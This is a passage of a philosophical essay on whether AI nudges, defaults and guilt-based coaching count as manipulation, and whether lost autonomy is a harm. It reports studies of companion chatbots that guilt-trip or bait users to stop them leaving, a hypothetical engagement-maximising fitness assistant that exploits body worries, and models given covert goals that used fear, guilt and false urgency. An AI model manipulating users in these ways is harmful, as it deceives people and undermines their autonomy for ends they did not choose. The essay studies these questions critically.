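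However, Levy's argument covers a default only to the extent that people keep it because they take it as advice. Researchers could test this by telling some customers that the app had filled their carts at random. If just as many kept the bowl, inertia would be the better explanation. The assistant in the lunch example is described as relying on inertia, so Levy's defence may not apply to that default, even if it applies to most real ones.

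People can also be manipulated while reasoning well. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that nudged people can reason well, since many of their rules of thumb are good ones. But a designer can rely on those people to guide themselves toward the designer's ends. For example, the restaurant with too many chickpeas could get rid of its stock because a customer sensibly trusts the suggestion in her cart.

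### Sunstein's test for manipulation

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein calls influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The test has no harm condition, and Sunstein says someone may enjoy a car that a salesperson manipulated them into buying. He includes the word "sufficiently" to exclude ordinary behaviour, such as a friend describing a plan in a cheerful voice.

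By this test, telling people that a tiny risk will triple is mildly manipulative, though it might be justified if it saves lives. Truthfully telling them what most of their neighbours do is not manipulative, because they can think about this information. Sunstein also tends to see a government campaign that describes what people lose by wasting energy as not manipulative, since they can still work out the overall effect.

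But Sunstein does consider it manipulation when banks use loss aversion to sell expensive overdraft cover by urging customers not to "lose" their protection. Bank customers can work out the overall effect too. The clearest differences are that the bank acts for its own benefit and the customers end up worse off. These are good reasons to object more strongly to the bank, but under a test based only on deliberation, they shouldn't affect which influence counts as manipulative.

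Defaults are also difficult for the test. Sunstein sees no manipulation when a default works as a suggestion, but finds the matter "less straightforward" when it works through inertia. He still concludes that defaults of the second kind are not manipulative, as long as nobody is hiding anything, because life is impossible without defaults. The story about Jones is a reply to the claim that life is impossible without them, so his conclusion has to depend mainly on the condition that nobody is hiding anything.

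Barnhill (2016) questions the test, partly because people can appropriately respond to some things without deliberating. Sunstein acknowledges this, giving the example of immediate attraction to certain foods. If appetite is a good way to choose lunch, almost no deliberation is needed for it to be "sufficient", and the assistant could influence the customer's appetite in many ways without failing the test.

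Sunstein's definition has since become narrower. In *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (American Academy of Sciences and Letters, 2026), he describes manipulation as a form of trickery. An openly prefilled cart doesn't look much like trickery, even if it contains a burger. It looks more like trickery if the app has led customers to expect it to choose dishes for their benefit.

### AI "choice engines"

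Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that AI *choice engines* can help people overcome biases while preserving their autonomy and respecting their dignity. A choice engine asks someone about their situation and preferences and then recommends what to choose. For a car, it might label the options Good, Better and Best, and include the fuel costs that a buyer with present bias would neglect.

Some choice engines would do more than recommend. One for pensions might put obstacles in front of plans with high fees, such as extra clicks or a message asking whether the employee is sure. Sunstein calls such obstacles "light patterns" when they help consumers. *Dark patterns*, which harm consumers, can use the same clicks and messages. Harm is what separates the two terms, but Sunstein's definition of manipulation doesn't require harm, so a light pattern could still be manipulative.

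There is also a positive argument that people's autonomy sometimes calls for nudging. Sunstein (2026), in *Ethical Nudging*, points out that some nudges let people save their limited time and attention for their most important concerns. The lunch customer may be glad not to think about lunch. But an assistant that told her how it picks dishes could give her the same benefit, so the argument doesn't explain why the assistant should not tell her.

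The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* suggests that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Liberals such as John Stuart Mill defended free choice partly because they thought people know their own lives best. If an AI system knows better than the user what she will want next year, that argument is weaker, even though she can still ignore the recommendation.

The welfarist objection to manipulation gets weaker for the same reason. Sunstein relies on real manipulators rarely being benign or all-knowing, but a good choice engine could come closer to all-knowing than a human official. However, Sunstein also asks why a manipulator who really cared about people wouldn't just try to persuade them. A human adviser may not have the time, but a chatbot can easily explain the same thing to a million people, so lack of time is a weaker justification for using one to manipulate them.

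### When the system picks the nudge for each person

Most nudges treat everyone alike. A shelf of healthy food, for example, is at the same height for all customers, who can see it and complain about it together. *Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) was an early warning about *adaptive choice architectures*, in which algorithms arrange the options. When an AI assistant arranges the options separately for each customer, she can't easily tell that it treats her differently from her colleagues.

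Personalisation can prevent harm, though. An assistant that has data on a customer's bad stomach won't preselect lentils for her, and a choice engine that has data on how little someone drives won't push him toward an efficient car. Sunstein similarly proposes sending the energy reports only to people who want them and would benefit. Better personalisation should therefore make a harm condition harder to meet, while giving the system more control over what each person chooses.

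A nudge also works differently in conversation. The customer can ask the assistant why it picked the bowl and assess the reason it gives, which she can't do with a shelf. But if she declines the bowl, the assistant can try again with a different framing. Repeatedly refusing a system that learns from each refusal is harder than declining a default once with a tap.

An optimising system chooses among these methods by their results. Suppose an assistant tries both explanations and silent defaults, and keeps whichever gets a customer to eat more healthy meals. One customer reads explanations, and chooses the healthy dish on 8 days in 10 with an explanation and 7 with a default. Another never reads them, and chooses it on 3 days in 10 with an explanation and 8 with a default. The assistant will explain things to the first customer and silently preselect for the second, so it uses inertia on the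 people who are thinking least about their choice. By Klenk's test it manipulates both customers, because it would have dropped the explanations as soon as they stopped working.

Replacing "healthy meals" with a better measure of welfare doesn't remove this problem, because the assistant would still be scored only on the outcome. A designer would have to restrict its methods separately, for example by letting it set a default only when it also explains why it chose that default.

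In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call for AI systems that actively support human flourishing, including health, purpose and close relationships, as well as avoiding harm. They warn that such a system could become paternalistic if it contains hidden values, pushes users toward a few of them and justifies these nudges as benevolent. To prevent this, they propose letting users and communities choose the goals. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help her act on her own higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets those goals. The lunch customer authorised a suggestion but never mentioned health, so the default isn't clearly consented guidance, even though she would endorse health as a goal.

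Leaving people alone also has drawbacks. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a dilemma in which people either become overwhelmed by complex decisions and lose their agency, or rely on AI systems that compromise their autonomy by controlling how choices appear to them.

### How well nudges work

Nudges may have much less influence than participants in this debate assume. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 440 estimates from over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough for the average person in the nudged group to score higher than about two-thirds of the comparison group. Changing how a choice is structured, such as by setting a default, had larger effects than providing information or reminders, and food choices were especially easy to influence.

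But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates such averages. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data, corrected for this publication bias, and got an average of only 0.04. With an effect of that size, the average nudged person would outscore about 52% of the comparison group. They found no good evidence of an effect overall. The effects varied a lot, so some nudges may still work well, and a near-zero average across reminders, labels and defaults is weak evidence about any particular default.

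Disclosure doesn't seem to stop defaults from working. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in hypothetical instructions for their medical care in case they became too ill to decide. They told participants about the default either beforehand or afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers, and the default still influenced their choices. Bruns and colleagues (2018) likewise found that a default for donations to climate protection worked about as well when they disclosed its likely influence, its purpose or both.

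These results are awkward for accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence, since a default can be disclosed and still change choices about as much as before. The results don't show whether people keep defaults out of inertia or because they take them as advice, since someone who has been warned about a default might keep it for either reason.

### Trials of AI nudges

Recent trials of AI nudges mostly measure behaviour. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 233 students in Beijing to receive one of three weekly messages about their electricity and hot water use: a text report, the report as an image, or the image plus personalised suggestions from a language model. Over five weeks, the students who got personalised suggestions used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room per day than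 those who got the text report. The saving in hot water was smaller and less certain.

The personalised messages contained more planning and more specific advice about appliances, so they probably worked largely by informing people. The aim was to conserve resources, and the students had little at stake. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone was happier or better off, so an uncomfortably short shower would have counted as a success.

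*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* is more relevant to the debate about biases. In this 2026 study, a language model wrote personalised product explanations that used framing or described what other people do, and the explanations shifted choices toward sustainable products. The researchers chose the behavioural strategies in advance, and the model only put them into words.

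The exercise trial in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* isolates the effect of letting a system choose the nudge. For 60 days, one group received no nudges and three groups received messages from the same library. The app chose each message and its timing at random for the first of these three groups, by fixed rules based on a survey for the second, and by *reinforcement learning*, which learns by trial and error what gets results, for the third. *Is it Time to Better Harness Artificial Intelligence for Improving Lifestyle Behaviours?* describes what appears to be the same trial, with more than 13,000 Fitbit users. Reinforcement learning added 200 to 300 steps a day, or two to three minutes of walking, compared with random or rule-based selection.

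Some studies measure outcomes closer to welfare. MIT Sloan reports on a three-week experiment with a generative AI tool that analyses people's food. On average, those who used it privately lost 1.43 kg, those who used it in a group chat lost 1.36 kg, and the remaining group lost 0.97 kg. Weight loss is a health outcome for many people, but it isn't considered utility, and three weeks is too short to know whether it lasted.

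Open offers can work too. ReachMD's *Online Grocery Swap Prompts Improve Diet Quality, Cut Carbon* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,201 American adults shopped online, some with prompts to swap products for healthier or more climate-friendly ones. The prompts led to healthier selections, although shoppers accepted only about a quarter of them. Between 77% and 87% of participants approved of the swaps and labels. The report doesn't describe the prompts as AI, but a food assistant could easily make such offers instead of filling the cart.

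### How people judge well-meant influence

Most Americans approve of most nudges, but their support depends on how the nudge works. In *American attitudes toward nudges*, Jung and Mellers (2016) surveyed two representative samples and found less support for defaults and changes to the order of options than for reminders and education. Respondents also saw these less popular nudges as a greater threat to autonomy. Jung and Mellers cite earlier evidence that people prefer nudges that benefit the person nudged, such as help with quitting smoking, to nudges that benefit society.

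So both the mechanism and the benefit seem to affect people's approval. This doesn't show which of them belongs in a definition of manipulation, because the surveys measured whether people found policies acceptable, and someone can accept a policy they consider manipulative.

Experiments on lying give a less favourable picture of benevolent influence. *Paternalistic Lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) reports seven studies with 2,260 participants. People appreciated lies that clearly left them better off than the truth would have, but resented *paternalistic* lies, in which the liar had to guess what was good for them. They doubted the liar meant well, felt the lie violated their autonomy and thought the liar had misjudged what they wanted.

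Participants in the experiments resented these lies even when they got the outcome they preferred, which suggests that people object to more than the results of such influence. They resented the lies less when the liars explained their good intentions, but the explanation didn't remove the resentment. A lie is more serious than a prefilled cart, but the assistant that silently picks the bowl is also guessing what its customer wants.

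## Emotional pressure toward a goal the user has stated

The running coach sends a message that makes its user feel guilty about staying in on a rainy day. She chose the goal herself, so the coach has to guess less about what its user wants than the lunch assistant does.

Suppose that a run has a considered utility of 5 for her and resting has 3. On rainy days she runs with probability 0.4, so her expected utility is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8. Guilt raises the probability to 0.9 and her expected utility to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8. If the distress of feeling guilty lowers her utility by less than 1.0, she is still better off on average, and a harm condition based on her overall welfare doesn't count the message as manipulation.

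She can gain on average and still lose on particular days. Out of 100 rainy days, she would have run on 40 anyway, and on 10 she stays in despite the message. On those 50 days, the message distresses her without any benefit. If the distress counts as a loss of 0.6 each time, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and an expected benefit of 0.5 × (2 − 0.6) = 0.7, for a net gain of 0.4.

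A jump from 0.4 to 0.9 is also much larger than chatbots usually achieve. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of trials with adolescents and young adults, pooled nine health-behaviour outcomes and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. That effect would raise her chance of running from 0.4 to only about 0.45. The expected gain would then be about 0.1, which even mild distress could cancel.

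### Whether the guilt is warranted

These numbers don't depend on whether she has anything to feel guilty about. Suppose one message truthfully reminds her that she planned to run today, and another tells her that she always lets herself down, although she has missed only two runs since autumn. If both raise the probability to 0.9 and cause the same distress, they get the same score. But the second message gives her a false belief about herself and makes her feel guiltier than she should about missing a run.

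According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts that treat manipulation as trickery explain guilt trips in this way: they trick people into inappropriate or excessive guilt. The encyclopedia also suggests that it may not be manipulative to make someone feel guilty about preferring something seriously immoral. Staying in when it rains isn't immoral, so perhaps mild disappointment is all that fits. If so, even the truthful message could be manipulative if its tone makes her feel much worse than that. (Noggle's recent account also covers pressure that works through weakness of will, but she ends up doing what she thinks is better, so any mistake would have to be in the guilt itself.)

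How upset someone is doesn't reliably show whether the distress is warranted. A runner may be very upset by the true news that she has missed too much training to finish a race she cares about. A little guilt does almost no harm, even though it may be undeserved.

### What the user agreed to

A user who enters "three runs a week" may only have stated a goal. She may also have asked for help with it, agreed to pressure in general, or agreed to this particular technique. These are easy to confuse because one set-up screen could include all of them.

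Suppose the app wouldn't open until she entered a weekly target. She has then only stated a goal. The target is evidence that she values running above resting, but it doesn't give the app permission to act on that evidence. A colleague who overheard her mention the target would know as much as the app does, but it would be odd for him to start sending her reproachful messages.

Suppose she writes "help me stick to this". A reminder, or a forecast showing a dry hour at six, is the sort of help she asked for. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, note that people willingly submit to persuasion in coaching and weight management. But they also describe a fitness coach who gives a client sound evidence about the health benefits of exercise while shaming them about their body. The client's request for help with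 exercise covers the evidence, but it doesn't obviously cover the shaming.

A user might switch on a setting called "push me hard", expecting blunt reminders. The app, which has access to her messages, might then tell her that her late father would have been disappointed in her. She agreed to pressure, but she could hardly have foreseen this. General agreement gives weaker permission when an AI system can choose from a huge range of techniques and tailor them to the user.

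The user's permission is clearest when she agrees to the technique itself. The app shows her a sample guilt message, explains how it is supposed to work, and lets her decide whether to turn it on. If she does, the guilt is more like a tool she uses on herself. This wouldn't be manipulation under accounts that require hidden influence, but it still might be under Kenton and colleagues' definition, which covers pressure that the target can see.

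Even this permission can go out of date. In January she finds running dull and decides to take up swimming instead. If a run is now worth 2 to her and resting is still worth 3, the message lowers her expected utility by 0.5, not counting the distress. A missed run doesn't show whether she is being lazy or has changed her mind, and guilt may hide the difference by making her go for the run rather than explain herself. The app could simply ask her whether she is skipping today or changing the plan.

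The goal itself may also result from pressure. Suppose she wanted to run once a week, but during set-up the app kept telling her that people who care about their health choose three runs, until she gave in. It now reminds her of "the promise you made to yourself". Three runs may well be good for her, so the pressure may not meet a harm condition. But if her agreement is supposed to make the guilt messages acceptable, it matters how the app got that agreement.

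People may also hold such goals less firmly. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined a randomised trial in which people reflected on their careers for four days, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly the same questions in an online form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, chatbot users ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful, with standardised effects of 0.07 and 0.04. Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 conversational turns from both studies. The chatbot asked again when people hesitated, whereas the form asked for each decision once. The people the chatbot pressed most ended up the most doubtful.

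This fits *self-determination theory*, which predicts that people hold choices less firmly if they made them under outside pressure. But nobody randomised how hard the chatbot pressed, so it may have pressed some people more because they were already doubtful. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) found that its chatbots increased commitment to goals indirectly, by seeming more like a social presence, but that stronger effects in the other direction offset this. The paper suggests reduced autonomy as one possible explanation.

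### Agreeing in advance

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged them to let him go. This is a *commitment device*, an arrangement someone makes to hold their later self to a decision. A runner could make one by giving a friend $20 and telling him to keep it if she skips her run.

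Guilt messages work differently from the ropes and the $20, although the runner also chooses them before she needs them, by turning them on in autumn. The ropes only stopped Ulysses from acting on his decision and had no effect on how he reached it. The $20 leaves the runner free to conclude that an evening on the sofa is worth the money. Guilt changes how she weighs the options, and if it is excessive, she weighs them badly.

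Ulysses also knew that if he begged, it would be because of the song. The runner may want to stay in because she is lazy, but she may also have a sore knee or a new interest in swimming, so her instructions from autumn have less authority over what she wants now. One solution is to let her cancel the messages at any time, with the change taking effect the next day. The delay would keep her from escaping on a whim, but she could still stop the messages if she wanted to in the morning.

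*Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (2025) follows one person preparing for a half marathon. The runner had to open the chat to get any encouragement, and often didn't during busy or low periods, when it would have been most useful. The paper recommends that future coaches detect signs such as missed runs and poor sleep and then send a message, with the runner's explicit consent. It also recommends making commitment devices optional, keeping prompts non-coercive, and letting users control how often prompts arrive. These safeguards matter because poor sleep and low mood may also make a guilt trip harder to resist.

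### Keeping someone to her resolution

In the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, Noggle also asks whether manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. The friend who manipulates a woman out of returning to an abusive partner is a difficult case for that view.

The friend seems to support her autonomy, because he helps her carry out her own decision to leave. Yet his tactic seems pro tanto wrong, since an honest method, such as asking her to recall why she left, would have been better. If both judgements are right, the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it undermines autonomy can't explain what is wrong with his tactic.

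Defenders of the view can deny that the tactic was wrong in any respect. Noggle thinks it is more plausible for them to distinguish short-term autonomy from overall autonomy. On this reply, an honest method would have been better because the friend undermines her autonomy for a while, but he didn't act wrongly on balance because she ends up with more autonomy overall.

This reply won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even for the sake of their own autonomy. Renzo objects that helpful manipulators don't treat the target as free to choose whether and how to pursue the goal, which suggests a similar view.

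The reply also works less well for the running coach. The friend steps in once, and the woman's freedom may depend on that intervention for years. The app presses the runner every rainy day, so the short-term losses add up, while each run adds little to her overall autonomy. She may gain autonomy in the long run if the messages help her learn to keep her own plans, but probably not if she runs only when the app makes her feel guilty.

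### Shame, fear and a person's own reasons

When a user skips a planned run, guilt about a broken promise at least concerns something she planned. A warning that one missed run will damage her heart gives her a false belief and a fear out of proportion to the risk. Body shaming shifts her attention from her plan to her appearance, and it may hurt long after the run is over. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes a hypothetical AI fitness assistant, trained to maximise engagement, that exploits users' worries about their bodies or withholds information about the risks of exercising too much. Such an assistant could keep a user running well past her goal, to the point of injury.

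El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish manipulation that bypasses reason from manipulation that counters it by triggering emotions the person is aware of. The running coach example doesn't fit this distinction very well. The runner is aware of her guilt, but it pushes her toward what she already judged best, so it hardly counters her reason. The same could be true of shaming a client who wants to exercise, so the objection to the shaming can't be just that it opposes the client's judgement. A better objection is that the shame is undeserved and is no reason to exercise.

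*Motivational interviewing* is a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for change instead of confronting them. Radboud University's *How a chatbot can give (ethical) advice on how to quit smoking* describes how the computer scientist Erkan Başar built it into chatbots by basing their conversations on experts' strategies. A running coach using this method might ask the user why she wanted to run this winter. She might reply that she sleeps better after running, and decide that better sleep is worth getting wet.

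Such a question may be less effective than guilt. Suppose it raises the chance of a run to only 0.6. Her expected utility is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, with no distress to subtract. Guilt gives her 4.8 minus the distress, so she is still better off with guilt if the distress lowers her utility by less than 0.6. A developer who considered only her welfare would then choose the guilt trip. Using the question as the baseline lowers the amount of distress at which guilt counts as harmful from 1.0 to 0.6, but a guilt trip that causes less distress than that still does not count as harmful.

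Motivational interviewing can steer people too. The counsellor chooses which answers to follow up, and a chatbot with a hidden aim could follow up only the ones that serve that aim. But the user can examine the reasons she gives, because they are her own. If she has lost interest in running, she may discover that she no longer has a good reason to do it, which is better than going for a run because she feels guilty.

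Chatbots seem able to follow the method of motivational interviewing. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot designed to help smokers move toward quitting, with 106 participants. In an automated assessment, 98% of its utterances met the method's standards, a higher rate than for human counsellors, though participants rated its empathy below that of typical counsellors.

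### What pressure does to people

Gentle coaching doesn't necessarily produce more exercise. Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, randomly assigned 54 people to use an exercise app for four weeks, with or without a language-model coach based on motivational interviewing. Both groups became more active, and the number of participants who met the guideline of 150 minutes a week doubled. The coached group had no apparent advantage in activity, although the study was too small to rule one out. But people with the coach reported enjoying exercise more and being kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. Counting only workouts would miss these benefits, and a coach that relied on guilt would work against them.

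*When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) compared human exercise partners with simulated ones in a six-month randomised trial. The humans motivated people through comparison and mutual responsibility, while the AI partners used steady encouragement and non-judgemental support. This difference seems appropriate, because someone who skips a session with an AI partner leaves nobody waiting and so doesn't have the reason to feel guilty that they would have with a friend.

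Some of the most direct evidence on guilt comes from companion chatbots, where the pressure goes against what users say they want. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 farewells to each of six apps. Five of the apps answered 37% of these farewells with manipulative messages, such as complaints that the user was leaving too soon, while the sixth, a wellness app, sent no manipulative messages.

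In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral reply, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot said that it existed only for them and begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds, and when it hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra time or messages. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages, because people wrote back to complain. So a message that looks like a guilt trip may keep people chatting without making them feel very guilty.

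In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and imagined being the user. Among those who read the begging, intention to stop using the app averaged 70 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 among those who read a neutral reply. A running coach that relied on guilt might likewise get a user to run today but later lead them to quit the app. However, the participants only imagined using the app, and the begging was about the chatbot's needs rather than a promise the user had made. The hint didn't make people want to leave, even though they saw it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so continued use is weak evidence that users don't find an app manipulative.

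Guilt may not be effective. In conversations about public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, though this may be because the model used them mainly on people who were already resisting. The model used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies when the researchers told it to and in 9% when they gave it only a hidden goal, but the two versions didn't differ significantly in how much they influenced people. Shen and colleagues found that automated manipulation detectors couldn't predict how much a conversation would change someone's beliefs. To learn how a guilt trip affected someone, researchers therefore have to measure its effects as well as check the transcript.

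Ordinary fitness apps already cause some of this distress. *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies* cites a survey of 95 people in which almost half reported feeling controlled, and feeling guilty because of the apps' persuasion. *Living well?*, a study of posts on X about commercial fitness apps, found posts in which users described feeling ashamed and disappointed, then giving up on the apps and on healthy behaviour. People with complaints may be more likely to post, so the study doesn't show how common these experiences are.

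Pressure can also make adherence harder to measure. *Family Support in Healthy Dietary Behaviours Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a review of research on human relationships, links pressure and criticism with poorer adherence to diets, and support that respects autonomy with better adherence. Nagging sometimes led people to abandon their diets in secret. If a runner similarly logged a run they hadn't done to stop the messages, the app would record it as a success.

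Asking people later whether they approve of the influence avoids some of these problems. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained systems to recommend articles based on users' actual preferences or their ideal ones. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got less engagement, but users felt they had spent their time better. The running app could similarly ask its users in spring whether they are glad it made them feel guilty. But suppose 100 people get the messages, 40 of them delete the app, and 54 of the remaining 60 say they are glad. The company could truthfully report 90% approval among its users without hearing from the 40 people most likely to object.

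## Whether lost autonomy counts as a harm

The runner who goes out because her app made her feel guilty may be glad of the run, and the office worker eats the better lunch. A defender of the harm condition can reply that both still lost some control over their decisions. If "harm" includes damage to the way a person decides, a definition can require harm and still cover benevolent manipulation.

### Process harm and outcome harm

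El-Sayed and colleagues define the output of a generative AI system as manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information.
- It does this in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision-making.

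The definition concerns the output's likely effects, so the system doesn't have to intend or achieve them. The user doesn't have to end up worse off either. But the condition about degraded decision-making resembles a harm condition, applied to the decision itself instead of its results.

A decision can involve outcome harm without process harm, or the reverse. In an example of the first from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone is persuaded by sound reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, but the child turns out to be allergic to one of the ingredients. The lunch default may be an example of the second, because the customer gets a better meal but makes the decision in a worse way.

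Akbulut and colleagues use the same distinction in a stronger form. On their view, manipulation "always creates process harm", but it causes outcome harm only if it changes what the target believes or does in a way that is against the target's self-interest. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that many ethicists consider manipulation intrinsically harmful, whatever its consequences.

If lost autonomy counts as a harm, defenders of the harm condition can answer the argument from beneficial manipulation. That argument depends on a case in which the target loses nothing, and no such case exists if manipulation always takes away some of the target's control.

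### If process harm is automatic

The difficulty is the word "always". Let $M$ stand for a mechanism condition, such as exploiting a bias, $O$ for outcome harm and $P$ for process harm. With the wider meaning of "harm", influence is manipulation if and only if

$$M \wedge (O \vee P)$$

To count as manipulation, an influence must meet the mechanism condition $M$ and cause one kind of harm or the other. If everything that meets $M$ involves $P$ by definition, the harm condition excludes nothing, and the definition covers the same cases as $M$ alone.

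A defender could answer that a clause can be true without excluding anything, just as the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees even though nobody needs to check them after counting the sides. That is fair, but it concedes the original dispute, since cases are now classified by the mechanism condition alone. It also gives up the main advantage of a harm condition, which was that researchers could check for lost money or lost sleep without first deciding whether the influence was manipulative.

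The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues doesn't have this problem, at least in principle, because an output could exploit a bias without degrading anyone's decision-making. When the car dealer uses loss aversion to offset a buyer's present bias, the buyer makes the choice an unbiased buyer would make, so the quality of her decision has arguably improved. But the definition covers damage to autonomy, quality *or* integrity, and a critic could say that the dealer damaged the buyer's autonomy or the integrity of her decision-making. Without some way to measure the three separately, a critic will nearly always be able to find one that got worse.

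### Measuring damage to a decision

If process harm is a real setback, we should be able to find cases where it is zero. One rough measure is how much a person's choice depends on the facts that matter to her. Suppose on some days the restaurant cooks its lentils in so much butter that the burger is healthier, and the menu says so. A customer who decides well will choose the lentil bowl less often on those days.

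The table gives invented probabilities that she chooses the bowl. The assistant in the middle row preselects the bowl every day, whether or not there is butter.

| What the customer gets | Bowl healthier | Burger healthier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cart | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Bowl always preselected | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Honest advice | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

On ordinary days she gets the better lunch far more often with the default than with the empty cart. But the default also reduces how much her choice depends on the facts, from 0.20 to 0.05. That reduction looks like process harm, and it doesn't depend on whether today's lunch was good.

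But another customer might never read the menu and always order the burger when her cart starts empty. The facts make no difference to her choice, and they still make none if she keeps the bowl whenever the assistant preselects it. The assistant used the same technique on her but, by this measure, did not reduce her autonomy. One small nudge may therefore cause no process harm, in which case even the wider harm condition excludes it.

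The measure has a loophole. If an assistant preselected the healthier dish each day, her orders would follow the facts almost perfectly, even though she would be thinking no harder than before. To measure her own decision-making, a researcher would have to change the facts without letting the assistant know. The measure also leaves out much of what people mean by autonomy, such as whether she would approve of how she came to decide. Any replacement would also have to allow for a result of zero, or the triviality objection would apply again.

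### Being wronged and being harmed

El-Sayed and colleagues say that manipulation is commonly considered a pro tanto wrong because it fails to respect people's autonomy, and that "therefore", in many accounts, some harm is inherent in the process. Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "pro tanto harmful" without first arguing that it is wrong, and cite the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

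The step from wrong to harm needs an argument, because not every wrong is a harm. A stranger who naps in an empty house wrongs the owner without leaving the owner any worse off. The encyclopedia is also an odd source for the claim, since it presents the argument that some manipulation is wrong for a reason other than harm.

The distinction matters because benefits can outweigh harms to the same person. Suppose the lost control harms the lunch customer by 0.5 on the meal scale, and the default benefits her by 1.5. She is 1.0 better off overall, so a harm condition about her overall welfare still isn't met. The proposal works only if the definition requires *some* harm, however small. That requirement is very easy to meet, because even honest advice takes up a little of her time.

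A complaint about being wronged doesn't weaken just because the person benefited. A patient whose surgeon tricked her into a successful operation may be much better off and still be owed an apology. So a person who objects to the trick is probably objecting to the wrong, and calling it a harm makes the objection easier to outweigh.

It's also unclear whether losing control is bad for everyone. By the standard of considered utility, a customer who would be glad never to think about lunch again may lose nothing, while one who hates being steered by apps may lose a lot. It is reasonable to hold instead that autonomy is part of a good life whether or not a person values it, but a definition of manipulation that depends on this view will not persuade people who reject it.

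### A moment's control and a lasting capacity

Losing control of one decision is different from becoming worse at making decisions. The runner who gives in to guilt on a wet Tuesday can think about Thursday's run as clearly as ever. But if after two years with the app she can't decide whether to exercise until it tells her how to feel, she has lost the ability to make that decision herself. Almost anyone would see that loss as a harm without needing a philosophical argument.

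A lasting loss of autonomy is an outcome harm, because it results from the influence, just as lost money or a sore knee might. El-Sayed and colleagues list autonomy harm alongside economic, physical and psychological harm in their map of the harms that AI persuasion can cause. The part of the proposal that is easiest to accept therefore requires a longer follow-up but no new category. That leaves only the momentary loss of autonomy as a "process harm", and it is much harder to tell apart from a harmless wrong.

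Lasting damage can also build up from steps too small to notice. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion in small, sometimes unnoticeable increments. Suppose each prefilled cart makes a customer 0.1% less likely to read the menu the next time her cart is empty. An experiment on a single lunch would not detect that effect, but after 250 working days, the chance that she reads the menu would have fallen by about 22%. One could object to the year of prefilled carts because of this harm, but it would be strange to say that any particular cart caused it.

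### Ten thousand participants

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure both sorts of harm in nine studies, one study for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. The 10,101 participants included 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. The studies used Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the domain, the question was whether they supported a policy, how they would split a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a riskier one, or which of two fictitious supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions:

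- *Explicit steering*: participants chatted with a model that had a covert goal, such as selling them on the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- *Non-explicit steering*: the model had the covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- *Control*: participants turned over static cards, whose arguments also favoured one side.

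Each chat lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to try the supplement.

To estimate process harm, Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check the replies from the policy studies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, sowing doubt about the participant's surroundings, sowing doubt about the participant's perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

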